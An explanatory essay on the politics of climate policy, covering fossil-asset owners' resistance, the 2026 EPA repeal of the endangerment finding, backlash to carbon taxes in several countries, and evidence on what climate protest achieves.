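The idea that carbon-intensive interests are strong in both parties fits American politics in the 1990s better than in the 2020s. If they were equally strong in both now, the change of president in 2025 should have affected federal climate rules less than it did. The coal industry has lost most of its jobs, and its remaining workers have less influence among Democrats.

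Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale argued in a 2021 article that climate politics is largely a contest over which assets will survive, which they call existential politics. Some people own assets that lose value under climate policy, such as oil fields, coal plants and gas pipelines. Others own assets that lose value as the climate changes, such as beachfront houses and farms in dry regions.

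If an oil field holds 100 million barrels and each will earn its owner a profit of $20, the field is worth roughly $2 billion, ignoring discounting. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of $50 a tonne adds $21.50 a barrel. If the owner had to absorb all of that charge, the field would be worth nothing. Customers would normally pay part of it, but an owner facing such a loss will fight regulation much harder than a polluter who can fit a filter and keep operating. Some of the largest owners are governments, including those of the oil-producing countries that resisted stronger language on fossil fuels at COP31.

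As warming gets worse, more people should find their own property at risk and demand action, though this may happen slowly. The owner of a beachfront house can instead ask for a sea wall or subsidised insurance, either of which protects the owner sooner and more surely than cutting emissions would.

Governments can also buy out the losers. In Olson's example, the households could cover the firms' entire $1 billion loss and each still be $10 better off. Germany agreed to pay two companies €4.35 billion for closing their lignite mines and power plants by 2038. Such deals are hard to arrange because taxpayers dislike rewarding polluters and companies may doubt that a later government will keep paying.

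### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In the United States, opponents of climate policy won perhaps their largest victory in February 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed the endangerment finding, its 2009 judgement that six greenhouse gases endanger public health or welfare. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to limit any pollutant from new vehicles that it judges to be such a danger. The finding became the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars, and later rules for power plants and oil and gas operations built on it.

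The EPA began reconsidering the finding in March 2025 at Trump's direction, and received over 570,000 comments on its proposal, according to Mondaq's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The final rule also repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles from model year 2012 onwards. The agency argued mainly that Congress never gave it authority over global climate change, and did not base the repeal on new findings about the climate. It added that limits on American vehicles would be futile because they could have no material effect on climate change, an excuse that almost any single source of emissions could make.

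Lee Zeldin, who runs the EPA, called the repeal the largest deregulatory action in American history and claimed it would save over $1.3 trillion. Conservative groups such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute had petitioned for it for years. Industry was less united, and the American Petroleum Institute supported repeal for vehicles but not for power plants and other fixed sites.

Companies had a practical reason to be cautious about the EPA's repeal of its endangerment finding. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a climate lawsuit against power companies because Congress had left the regulation of their emissions to the EPA. If the EPA has no such authority, companies lose part of that defence and may face different rules in different states. Mondaq's *EPA Rescinds The Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* warned businesses not to treat the repeal as an unqualified win. In Reason's *Will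 Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a law professor who sympathises with the EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act called the repeal "a costly, symbolic gesture". He thought its legal arguments were weak because the Supreme Court had rejected that reading in 2007.

Lobbying by firms protecting their profits only partly explains the repeal. The administration went further than the oil industry's main trade association had asked. Conservative hostility to regulation probably mattered at least as much, though industry may have encouraged that hostility in earlier decades.

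Seventeen health and environmental organisations, including the American Lung Association and the Sierra Club, challenged the repeal on 18 February in the federal appeals court in Washington. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* reports that a coalition of 24 states, joined by cities and counties, followed in March. The opponents of repeal were well organised too, and most American voters favoured regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. The agency went ahead with the repeal despite this opposition, though the challengers may still persuade the judges.

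The case has moved slowly, partly because the challengers asked for delays. In April the court postponed the main written arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions, according to Menton (2026) in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*. In June health and environmental groups sued over the procedure behind the repeal, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*. In July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days, complaining that the EPA had replaced its analysis of futility after the public had commented on an earlier one. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects the challengers want to keep the case from reaching the Supreme Court until 2029, when a Democrat might become president. The delay also hurts the challengers, because the repeal remains in force.

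A group of young people asked the court in May to suspend the repeal, arguing that it threatened their lives and burdened their religious freedom. The other challengers took no position on the request, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Venner v. EPA* (2026). *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that the court refused the request on 5 October. By early December the court had apparently not ruled on whether the repeal was lawful.

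In September the EPA repealed the 2024 carbon limits on existing coal plants and the strictest limits on new gas plants, mostly on grounds of cost and feasibility. It also proposed to repeal the remaining power plant limits, using much of the reasoning it had applied to vehicles (National Law Review, 2026, *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules, Punts Questions of Broader Authority*). New York and other states challenged the September repeal on 1 October (Setty, 2026, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*).

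### Companies that wanted action and countries without oil lobbies

Some large companies have supported climate policy. Before the Waxman-Markey vote, General Electric, Duke Energy and the oil company BP joined a coalition that called for emissions trading. In 2010 two Texas oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, paid for much of a campaign to suspend California's climate law through a ballot measure. Technology investors and environmental groups raised more money to defend the law, and voters kept it by a wide margin. In 2025, however, clean-energy firms failed to stop Congress from cutting back their tax credits.

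Some corporate support for climate policy also commits a company to little. ExxonMobil said for years that it favoured a carbon tax, but in 2021 campaigners secretly filmed one of its lobbyists saying that such a tax would never happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. Its chief executive said that the lobbyist did not represent the company's position. Meng and Rode's use of share prices is valuable partly because it doesn't require judging which statements are sincere.

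Countries where private fuel companies have little power have also delayed acting on climate change. China's largest coal and electricity companies belong to the state. After power shortages in 2021, officials approved more than 100 gigawatts of new coal plants in each of the next two years. State companies and coal-mining provinces can lobby inside the government, so China's example doesn't rule out industry influence, but officials who fear blackouts have a reason to build power stations even if nobody lobbies them.

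Ireland has hardly any coal or oil industry, yet its environmental agency projected in 2025 that the country would cut emissions by at most 23 per cent by 2030, against a legal target of 51 per cent. Farming causes more than a third of Irish emissions, and farmers are well organised, so Olson's argument may still apply. But nearly every climate policy hurts some organised group, so anyone who looks for a powerful group that stood to lose from a failed policy will usually find one. Testing the explanation therefore requires cases in which similar groups failed to block a policy or accepted a deal.

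Denmark has a large and politically powerful farm industry, but in 2024 it agreed to tax livestock emissions from 2030, after negotiating the terms with the main farmers' organisation. Farmers got large deductions from the tax and money for changing how they use their land. Organised groups that stand to lose from a policy evidently can't always block it, and a government willing to bargain can sometimes get their consent.

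Bargaining with a few organisations does not help when many people lose. In Olson's example every household gains $20, but a tax on petrol or heating leaves many households worse off, at least if they judge by the bill.

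## Public resistance to visible carbon costs

Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of $80 a tonne adds about 18 cents a litre. A driver who buys 50 litres every two weeks pays an extra $9.20 each time, or about $240 a year. If the government shares out the revenue and sends the driver $300, the driver is $60 better off, leaving heating aside. The driver also still saves 18 cents in carbon charges for each litre they don't buy, because the rebate doesn't depend on how much anyone drives.

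But the driver sees the higher price on a large sign at every fill-up, while the rebate may come once a year as a line on a tax form. Oil prices can also move the pump price by more than 18 cents within months. Few drivers know how much of a price rise comes from the tax, so a politician who blames the whole rise on the tax can sound plausible.

People who dislike a visible carbon charge may only say so in a survey, or they may vote against it in a referendum or join a backlash, meaning organised or electoral opposition to a policy that a government has adopted or announced. Surveys are a poor guide to votes and backlash. Polls overstated support for carbon taxes before referendums in Washington State and Switzerland, but people can also complain about a tax for years without voting out the government that imposed it.

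### Retreats in Australia, France, Canada and the EU

Australia's Labor government began charging large emitters A$23 a tonne in July 2012, although the prime minister, Julia Gillard, had promised before the 2010 election not to introduce a carbon tax. The government exempted ordinary motorists and compensated most households through tax cuts and higher benefits, but electricity bills rose. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, promised to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election and repealed the tax in July 2014. Voters also had other reasons to reject Labor, which had replaced its leader twice in just over three years.

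France began taxing carbon at €7 a tonne in 2014. The rate reached €44.60 in 2018, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. In November 2018, when fuel was already expensive, protesters in yellow high-visibility vests blocked roads and roundabouts across the country. The movement grew on social media, with no party or union behind it. President Emmanuel Macron had just abolished most of the wealth tax, which made it easy to argue that motorists were paying for a tax cut for the rich. The government dropped the planned increases within weeks.

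In 2019, Canada's federal government introduced a carbon charge in provinces without a comparable policy, starting at C$20 a tonne. By April 2024 it had reached C$80, which added 17.6 Canadian cents to a litre of petrol. Most of the revenue went back to households, and parliament's budget office had estimated that 80 per cent of them would receive more than they paid. The Conservatives campaigned against the charge with Tony Abbott's slogan, "axe the tax". Mark Carney became Liberal prime minister in March 2025, cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April and won an election four weeks later. He kept carbon pricing for industry.

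European Union governments have postponed the start of the bloc's second emissions trading system, ETS2, from 2027 to 2028. The system will make fuel suppliers buy permits for the carbon dioxide from petrol, diesel and heating fuels. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked the European Commission in a letter to resist calls for more delay, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026). German drivers have paid a national carbon price since 2021, so Merz has less to fear from a European one than governments whose voters would be paying for the first time.

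France, Czechia and other governments warned that the EU carbon market due to launch in 2028 could widen opposition to climate policy if it seemed to raise bills, according to a Bulgarian report, *Европейският съюз договори нови мерки за пазара на въглеродни емисии*. Ministers have since agreed to restrain the price by releasing 40 million extra permits, instead of 20 million, when it passes €45 a tonne in 2020 prices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*. A €45 carbon price adds about 10 cents to a litre of petrol. The dispute continued in November 2026, when eight countries jointly defended the EU's carbon market against calls for delay, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market*.

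### Washington State's three votes

Voters in Washington State rejected proposals to tax carbon in 2016 and 2018. The legislature then created a carbon market without a public vote, and since January 2023 large polluters and fuel suppliers have had to buy permits. Opponents said the market had raised petrol prices by as much as 50 cents a gallon, or about 13 cents a litre, and gathered enough signatures to force a vote on repeal. In November 2024 about 62 per cent voted to keep the market.

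Opinion may not have changed much between the votes, because in all three most people chose to leave things as they were, which in 2024 meant keeping the carbon price. By then the revenue was paying for free public transport for young people, and many poorer households had just received $200 off their electricity bills. State law also required the ballot paper to list the kinds of spending that repeal would reduce. The law's defenders had a much larger campaign budget too, so Washington's design might not survive everywhere, but the vote shows that people will sometimes choose to keep a charge they can see at the pump.

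### Rebates that people overlook or don't believe in

The French carbon tax of 2018 did not include a rebate for everyone. Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, examined whether people would have accepted a tax that did. In February and March 2019 they asked more than 3,000 people about a tax of €50 a tonne that would add 11 cents to the price of a litre of petrol, with a payment of €110 a year to every adult. A couple would receive €220 a year, enough to cover the tax on 2,000 litres of petrol, or on less if they also heated with gas or oil.

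Using data on household spending, Douenne and Fabre estimated that 70 per cent of households would gain from the tax. Only 14 per cent of respondents expected to gain, and 10 per cent approved of the tax. Most respondents' expectations about their own finances would have been too pessimistic even if nobody had cut their fuel use. Only 20 per cent thought the tax would benefit poorer households, and 17 per cent thought it would be effective against pollution and climate change.

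People who hate a tax may persuade themselves that they will lose by it, so a correlation between opposing the tax and expecting to lose is weak evidence of which came first. The researchers therefore offered other versions in which only the poorest 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of people would get the money. Someone poorer than 65 per cent of the population would receive a payment under the 40 per cent version but not under the 30 per cent one, and was randomly shown one of the two. Believing that they would gain made people about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax, and believing that it would cut emissions made them 40 points more likely. These estimates apply only to people whose beliefs the experiment changed, who probably did not include committed opponents. Respondents took in bad news about the policy correctly but tended to dismiss good news, especially if they already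 opposed it.

Many Canadians did not know that they had received a carbon rebate. Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues surveyed people in five provinces up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Two of the provinces, Saskatchewan and Ontario, had the federal carbon charge and rebate. Soon after the first rebates, 75 per cent of respondents in Saskatchewan knew they had received one, but only 55 per cent in Ontario did.

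| Province | Average rebate (C$) | Average guess (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | 444 | 268 |
| Ontario | 217 | 149 |
| Alberta | 0 | 83 |
| British Columbia | 0 | 63 |
| Quebec | 0 | 54 |

Mildenberger's team then showed half of the respondents in Saskatchewan and Ontario a mock-up of their own tax return with their actual rebate on it. Support for the charge did not change. People who saw the figure became less likely to think that the rebate covered their costs, and this shift was concentrated among Conservatives. Perhaps the rebate looked small next to what they imagined they were paying, since nobody showed them the cost.

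Switzerland has returned part of its carbon tax revenue to residents since 2008, as a discount on health insurance. In a 2019 survey of 1,050 people, only 12 per cent knew that most of the revenue went back to the public. When the researchers asked people to check their insurance papers, support for the tax rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and support for raising the tax did not change.

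A tax credit and an insurance discount are easy to miss, so neither is a good test of a rebate that people can't overlook. Canada came closer to such a test in 2022, when it began paying households every three months, but many didn't recognise the deposit, and the government didn't give it a clearer name until 2024. The charge ended about a year later, and by then most Canadians had probably made up their minds about it.

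### When people really do lose

Some opponents of climate policy are right that it costs them money. In July 2018 Milan's mayor announced a weekday ban on older, more polluting cars across most of the city. The ban was mainly meant to clean the air, but it imposed costs on drivers much as a climate policy would. Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,073 car owners in January 2021 for *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*. The median loss reported by owners of banned cars was €3,750, about 17 per cent of a typical resident's yearly income.

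The ban covered diesel cars built to the Euro 4 emission standard, but not Euro 4 petrol cars or any car built to the next standard, Euro 5. The researchers compared how diesel and petrol owners voted among people with Euro 4 cars, then subtracted the same difference among people with Euro 5 cars to remove any general tendency of diesel owners to vote differently. They estimated that the ban made owners of the banned cars about 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the Lega, the right-wing populist party that opposed it, in the European election of May 2019. About 24 per cent of the sample voted for the Lega. The separate estimates ranged from 9 to 18 points, and they rely on people remembering how they voted 20 months earlier.

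The owners objected to bearing so much of the cost themselves, but they did not turn against environmentalism. Colantone and colleagues found them as likely as other drivers to support making Italy climate-neutral by 2050, and somewhat more interested in paying to plant a tree. The mayor's party did not measurably lose votes among them, since nearly half of those who switched to the Lega came from very small parties.

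In Ontario, wind turbines were the visible cost of climate policy. A 2009 law removed local councils' power to refuse wind farms, and developers built where the wind was strong and they could get land. *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2016) uses this siting pattern to compare voting in similar areas with and without turbines. According to an earlier version of the study, the governing provincial Liberals lost 4 to 5 points of vote share where a turbine had been proposed and about 10 points where one was running. The loss was detectable up to 3 kilometres away. The federal Liberals, who had nothing to do with the law, lost far less, so voters mostly knew which level of government was responsible.

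She put the total at 6,050 votes, in an election where more than four million people voted. The Liberals fell one seat short of a majority and in effect stopped new wind farms, although 90 per cent of Ontarians polled the year before had supported wind power in their region. A few thousand angry residents in the right districts may well threaten a government more than the mild disapproval of millions.

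### Losses, distrust, unfairness or party politics

Real losses explain the resistance in Milan and rural Ontario well. They explain less of the resistance to Canada's carbon charge, since most households came out ahead counting only the charge and rebate. But a policy that benefits 80 per cent of households can still cost a rural commuter hundreds of dollars. The budget office also published bleaker estimates in 2023 that included the effects on jobs and investment income. Conservatives quoted them widely, and the office later admitted that it had wrongly included the effects of carbon pricing on industry.

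Distrust could explain why people count the tax and ignore the rebate, much as it made Americans doubt the promised benefits of pension reform. The French respondents had just lived through several years of a rising tax with no rebate, and Douenne and Fabre suggest that an unfair reform can leave people pessimistic about a later, fair one. But distrust alone would make people doubt both good and bad news from the government. The French respondents' readiness to believe only the bad news looks more like motivated reasoning, although someone who thinks governments always understate the cost of a tax might respond the same way.

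Perceived unfairness affects support for climate policies in many countries. In the OECD's 20-country survey, expected harm to the poor was among the beliefs that shaped people's support for a policy, while worry about climate change did not help predict it (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, *Fighting Climate Change*, 2025). Support for a carbon tax also depended on how the money would be used. According to an earlier version of the paper, 37 per cent of people in rich countries supported a tax that gave everyone an equal payment, and about 60 per cent supported one that funded green infrastructure or lower income taxes. A majority also supported a tax that funded payments to the poorest households. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggest that people prefer bans to taxes partly because the rich can pay a tax and continue polluting.

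In the same survey, 60 per cent of people in rich countries favoured banning polluting cars from city centres, which is roughly what Milan did. People can easily support a ban in a survey when it would not affect their own cars.

Parties can turn public resentment of a carbon price into its repeal, and they also influence what people notice. By May 2020, 81 per cent of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan backed carbon pricing, compared with 13 per cent of Conservatives, though both groups faced the same charge and received the same rebate. But the yellow vests succeeded without a party. Canada's Conservatives also opposed the charge in 2019, when it was C$20 a tonne, and the Liberals stayed in office. The campaign against it succeeded only after the price had quadrupled and inflation had led people to resent their household bills. Party opposition therefore seems to work best when people already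 feel poorer, whether or not the tax is the reason.

### What has reduced resistance

Compensation probably helps if it reaches the people who lose. Milan offered grants towards replacing a banned car, and owners who received one were no more likely than unaffected drivers to switch to the Lega. But owners had to apply, and at first only those on low incomes could. Some got the money after the election, so the people who applied may have been less angry to begin with. An equal payment to everyone does not match people's losses, because it gives a city cyclist as much as a commuter with no bus. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found more opposition to climate policies among people with poor public transport.

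In LSE's *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished* (2015), Stokes proposes that wind farm developers consult residents early and, if necessary, share revenue with them. Her study tested neither idea, but revenue sharing would at least give residents near a turbine a benefit that people farther away do not get.

Public support also depends on timing. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city for a seven-month trial in 2006 before holding a referendum on the charge. Most residents had opposed it beforehand, but after they saw traffic fall, a narrow majority voted to keep it. A carbon tax can't win support this way, because drivers won't notice its effect on the climate. But its revenue can fund things people would miss if it were repealed, as carbon revenue did in Washington. Governments can also avoid raising fuel taxes when oil is expensive, which France failed to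 do.

Other governments have made the cost less visible to consumers. Canada still charges industry for carbon. Australia never brought back its old scheme, but in 2023 it tightened emission limits on its largest industrial sites. Companies can pass some of the cost on to customers, but it doesn't appear on receipts. Subsidies and efficiency standards also hide costs. Douenne and Fabre found that the French prefer both to taxes, though these policies may cost more for each tonne of emissions avoided. Regulation can still provoke resistance when households see what it will cost them. In 2023 Germany's plan to phase out new gas and oil boilers, which left households expecting to pay for heat pumps, caused far more uproar than its carbon price on petrol, and the government had to weaken the plan.

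### How long the reaction lasts

The electoral damage has often been short-lived. Milan's mayor was re-elected in the first round in 2021, and Ontario's Liberals regained their majority in 2014. But familiarity doesn't always bring approval. Ontario's Liberals lost more votes over turbines that were already running than over those that were only planned. In Switzerland, most residents still didn't know about the rebates after more than a decade of receiving them.

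Politicians seem to stay wary of carbon pricing even after voters' opposition has eased. No Australian government has tried to restore the carbon price since 2014, even though Labor returned to power in 2022. In France, polls before and after the yellow vest protests found about half the population willing to accept some increase in the carbon tax, so the near-total rejection of early 2019 was partly temporary. Even so, the rate was still €44.60 in 2025.

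## The effects of climate protest

Climate activists have blocked roads, as the yellow vests did, and millions of people have marched for climate action, but no government has given way to them as fast as France's did over fuel tax. Their demands are harder to meet, because a government can cancel a tax increase quickly, whereas replacing coal plants and gas boilers takes decades. A minister can therefore agree with the marchers and still do very little.

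The recent wave of protest began in August 2018, when Greta Thunberg, then 15, sat outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. Her strike grew into Fridays for Future, an international movement of school strikes. In April 2019 a new British group, Extinction Rebellion, blocked Waterloo Bridge and Oxford Circus in London for days. Just Stop Oil, another British group, started in 2022 and disrupted motorways, museums and sports matches to press the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects.

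### How protest might turn concern into policy

A march gets climate change into the news, so voters who already care may think of it when they choose a candidate. It also shows people how many others care, which most people underestimate. Marches give politicians better evidence of commitment than polls do, because marchers give up a day to take part. A blockade can put more direct pressure on politicians by causing disruption until conceding looks easier than resisting.

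Radical protesters may also help moderate ones, which the sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect in 1984. Someone who finds the charity Friends of the Earth too demanding may think it sensible next to people who glue themselves to a road. According to Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations in the 1960s when more radical ones were active.

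Disruptive protest can put people off. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) argue in *The activist's dilemma* that the tactics that win attention tend to lose sympathy. Opponents of climate policy can protest too, and Jones and Youngs (2024) describe civic action as both a prompt for ambitious policy and a possible obstacle to it.

### Opinion that shifts before the protest

People protest where and when concern is already high, which makes the effects of protest hard to measure. A university town has more marchers and more Green voters than a mining town, but it would have more Green voters even if nobody had marched.

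In *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, Streyczek (2025) studied Last Generation, a German group that blocked roads and sprayed public buildings with orange paint. He compared people interviewed in the two weeks before and after 29 of its protests with people interviewed on the same days in areas without protests. Support for the Green Party and worry about the environment rose a day or two before the protests and fell back soon afterwards. The rise came entirely from people who followed the news every day and already preferred a party.

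Last Generation rarely announced its protests, so people can't have been reacting to them in advance. Something in the news had probably prompted both the public and the activists to react. A cruder comparison might have attributed the change to the protest.

Streyczek found no significant effect of the protests themselves, but his estimates are very imprecise. The share of people who worried a lot about the climate was 3 percentage points higher after a protest, with a margin of error of about 9 points. That is compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 12.

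### Attention without the message

Disruption attracts attention. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, counted articles in British newspapers and found that Just Stop Oil got more coverage in April 2023 than Extinction Rebellion, even though Extinction Rebellion held a peaceful march in London that month that was at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. Two of the three researchers have belonged to other civil disobedience groups, but anyone can check their count by repeating it.

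Much of this coverage left out what the protesters wanted. Only 14 per cent of the articles about Just Stop Oil mentioned oil and gas licences. Reporters also quoted the activists about half as often in June 2023 as in April 2022. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 people (about 7 per cent) could say with reasonable accuracy what it was demanding.

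The group may still have helped to put licences on the agenda. Articles mentioning them rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. But the government announced at the end of July that it would grant more than a hundred new licences, which would have made news anyway.

### Support for the cause and for the protesters

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil activists climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. Social Change Lab knew of the plan and had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

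| | Average score before | Average score after | Change linked to each extra point of awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 | – |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 | +0.14 |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 | +0.09 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 | −0.05 (not significant) |

People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also become slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, as the radical flank effect predicts, but the effect looks small. Each one-point rise in awareness went with a 0.09-point rise in support. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on average, which accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support, or a third. The share of people who supported the charity's goals rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent over the same fortnight, so the protest may have been responsible for about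 one percentage point of that rise.

The COP27 climate summit overlapped with the blockade and could explain much of the rest. People were not randomly assigned to hear about Just Stop Oil, and those who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the group and the summit. But closer attention to the summit should also have made them more supportive of climate policy than other people, and it didn't.

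The policy result is more relevant to the gap between awareness and action. Support for climate policies rose, but the rise was not concentrated among the people who had learned most about Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab attributes it to the summit. It also saw hints that the protest slightly reduced support for climate policy among people who already disliked Friends of the Earth and slightly increased it among the group's admirers, though the changes over the fortnight were too small to be sure.

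Experiments can separate the effect of protest from the concern that prompts it, because researchers decide who reads about which protest. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments, with a total of 3,399 participants according to Psyciencia. Participants consistently gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalised property, whether the movement opposed abortion or campaigned for animal rights. In five of the six experiments, disliking the tactics also reduced support for the cause. Feinberg and colleagues attributed the effect to people seeing the tactics as immoral and therefore feeling they had less in common with the movement.

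Experiments have produced mixed results on whether climate protests that reduce support for the protesters also reduce support for climate action. In a preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, extreme tactics reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and moderate groups did not benefit. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which readers turned against the activists but not against climate action. *The Radical Flank* (2024) found that contrasting radicals with moderates helped the moderates and hurt the radicals. Mannoni found mostly no effect in either direction in an Italian experiment on protests that targeted artworks.

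Reading a paragraph about a blockade is very different from living through three years of them, so polls taken during Just Stop Oil's campaign are a useful check. Berglund and colleagues found that British worry about climate change barely changed between 2022 and 2025. In their 2023 poll, 82 per cent of people called climate change an important issue, while only 16 per cent had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. Most people evidently disliked the group but still cared about climate change.

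Support for a ban on new licences fell in mid-2023 but had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues blame the government's arguments for the fall, because the people who changed their minds were mainly Conservative voters and hardly anyone knew that the ban was Just Stop Oil's demand. By the same reasoning, Just Stop Oil can't take much credit for the recovery.

*The Impacts of Climate Activism* (Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 studies and finds strong evidence that activism moves public opinion and news coverage in a pro-climate direction, though the effect varies with context and tactics. "Strong" refers to confidence that the effect exists, not to its size. Commons Library's summary for campaigners, also titled *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, mentions a German panel study in which concern rose by about 1.2 percentage points after protests.

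### Votes for Green parties

Peaceful mass protest seems to have won the Greens some votes in Germany. Valentim's *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes* compares changes in the Green vote between places that had Fridays for Future protests and places that had none. This accounts for lasting differences between places, such as a university town's loyalty to the Greens, but not for the possibility that concern was already rising faster in the towns that went on to hold protests.

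Valentim found that the Greens gained where there had been a protest, and gained more where there had been several. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) puts the gain at about 2.2 percentage points for any protest and about 0.5 for each further one. The fund pays for disruptive protest and so has an interest in such results, but Commons Library gives a similar range of 2 to 2.5 points. Repeated protests seem to have persuaded voters to support the movement's policies without changing their other environmental behaviour.

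Another German study suggests that protest played a small part in the Greens' national success. The study combined records of nearly 4,000 protests with mobile phone data on people's movements to estimate how many people from each county took part. The Greens gained 6.3 percentage points in elections between 2019 and 2021, and the ifo Institute, a German economic research institute, attributes 0.45 of those points to the protests. The link between protests and Green voting appeared only among people with children. That makes reverse causation less likely, since a general rise in local concern should have influenced childless voters too. Teenagers who went on strike may have persuaded their parents.

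The electoral gains did not last. The German Greens won 20.5 per cent of the vote in the European election of 2019 and 11.9 per cent in 2024. By then they had been in government during an energy crisis and a dispute over gas boilers, so the fall doesn't prove that the effect of the protests wore off. Few studies have followed voters long enough to test whether it did.

### What politicians say and what they enact

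British MPs responded to school strikes in their constituencies mostly on Twitter. Barrie, Fleming and Rowan (2023), in *Does Protest Influence Political Speech?*, analysed 2.4 million tweets and about 150,000 parliamentary speeches by 553 MPs between June 2017 and December 2019. On the day of a local protest, MPs posted an average of about 0.2 extra tweets each about the climate. The average increase over that day and the next was 0.109 tweets a day.

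Barrie and colleagues compared each MP's behaviour with that MP's usual behaviour and with what other MPs did in the same week, so a greener constituency or a busy week of climate news can't explain the extra tweets. They found no effect on speeches in parliament, even when they allowed MPs until the next sitting to speak. They had chosen Britain because all the main parties supported climate policy, which made an effect especially likely.

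This method can't detect the effect of a protest that influences every MP at once. Together, MPs posted about 6 climate tweets a day in 2017 and 2018 and 34 a day in 2019, while their climate speeches rose from one a day to nearly four. The national protests may well have contributed more to that increase than local ones did, but we can't observe what MPs would have done without any protests.

There is even less evidence that protest changes laws. In May 2019 MPs passed a motion declaring a climate emergency, but it had no legal force. Jeremy Corbyn, who proposed it, referred to the surge in activism. In June parliament adopted a binding target of net-zero emissions by 2050, but ministers had asked their advisers about such a target in October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion held its first big protest. The occupation of London therefore did not start the process, though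 it may have made the law easier to pass.

Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2021 that the country's climate law was inadequate, and the government then raised its 2030 emissions-reduction target from 55 to 65 per cent. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* points out that the ruling followed the protests. Some of the movement's activists helped bring the case, but the judges based their decision on the constitution, and the lawsuit might have succeeded without the protests.

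Insulate Britain, which blocked motorways in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, is one of the few groups whose effect on policy anyone has tried to quantify. According to the Commons Library, researchers estimated a 10 per cent chance that the group brought forward a package of insulation measures by about a year, an expected gain of about five weeks.

### Smaller crowds and longer sentences

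Far fewer people march now than in 2019. Fridays for Future claimed 1.4 million participants in Germany on one day in September 2019, but only about 75,000 at its national strike five years later. The pandemic stopped the marches in 2020, and inflation and the war in Ukraine then competed for people's attention. If winning votes depends on repeated exposure to protests, as Valentim argues, this sustained decline matters more than low turnout at any single march.

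Protests came to rely partly on disruption instead of large crowds, since ten people are enough to block a road. The typical Last Generation protest in 2022 had about that many. Small groups are also easier to dismiss as a fringe. Last Generation gave up road blockades in January 2024, and Just Stop Oil announced the end of its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying it had won. The Labour government had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences, but Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether any party would have acted differently without the group.

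Meanwhile, British protest law became much harsher. A 2022 law set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance, and a 2023 law created new offences such as attaching oneself to a road or building. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison for planning the M25 blockade. The Court of Appeal shortened all five sentences in March 2025, reducing the longest from five years to four.

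The Conservative government used Just Stop Oil to justify tougher laws, so the group's tactics may have made protest riskier for everyone. But the public already favoured such laws. In February 2022, before Just Stop Oil became known, 63 per cent supported making it a crime to use tactics such as blocking roads. In 2023 only 29 per cent thought prison was the right punishment for non-violent disruption of this kind. But when YouGov asked about Just Stop Oil's activists by name in 2024, a majority approved of their sentences.

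### Whether protest narrows the gap

Protest probably closes a small part of the gap between awareness and action. It is best at getting attention, which has some value because most people already knew about climate change but few ranked it first. Large, peaceful and repeated marches have the better record, adding a point or two to public concern and perhaps two points to support for a Green party. Disruption by small groups has mostly made the protesters unpopular. Evidence that it also turns the public against climate policy comes more from experiments than from polls.

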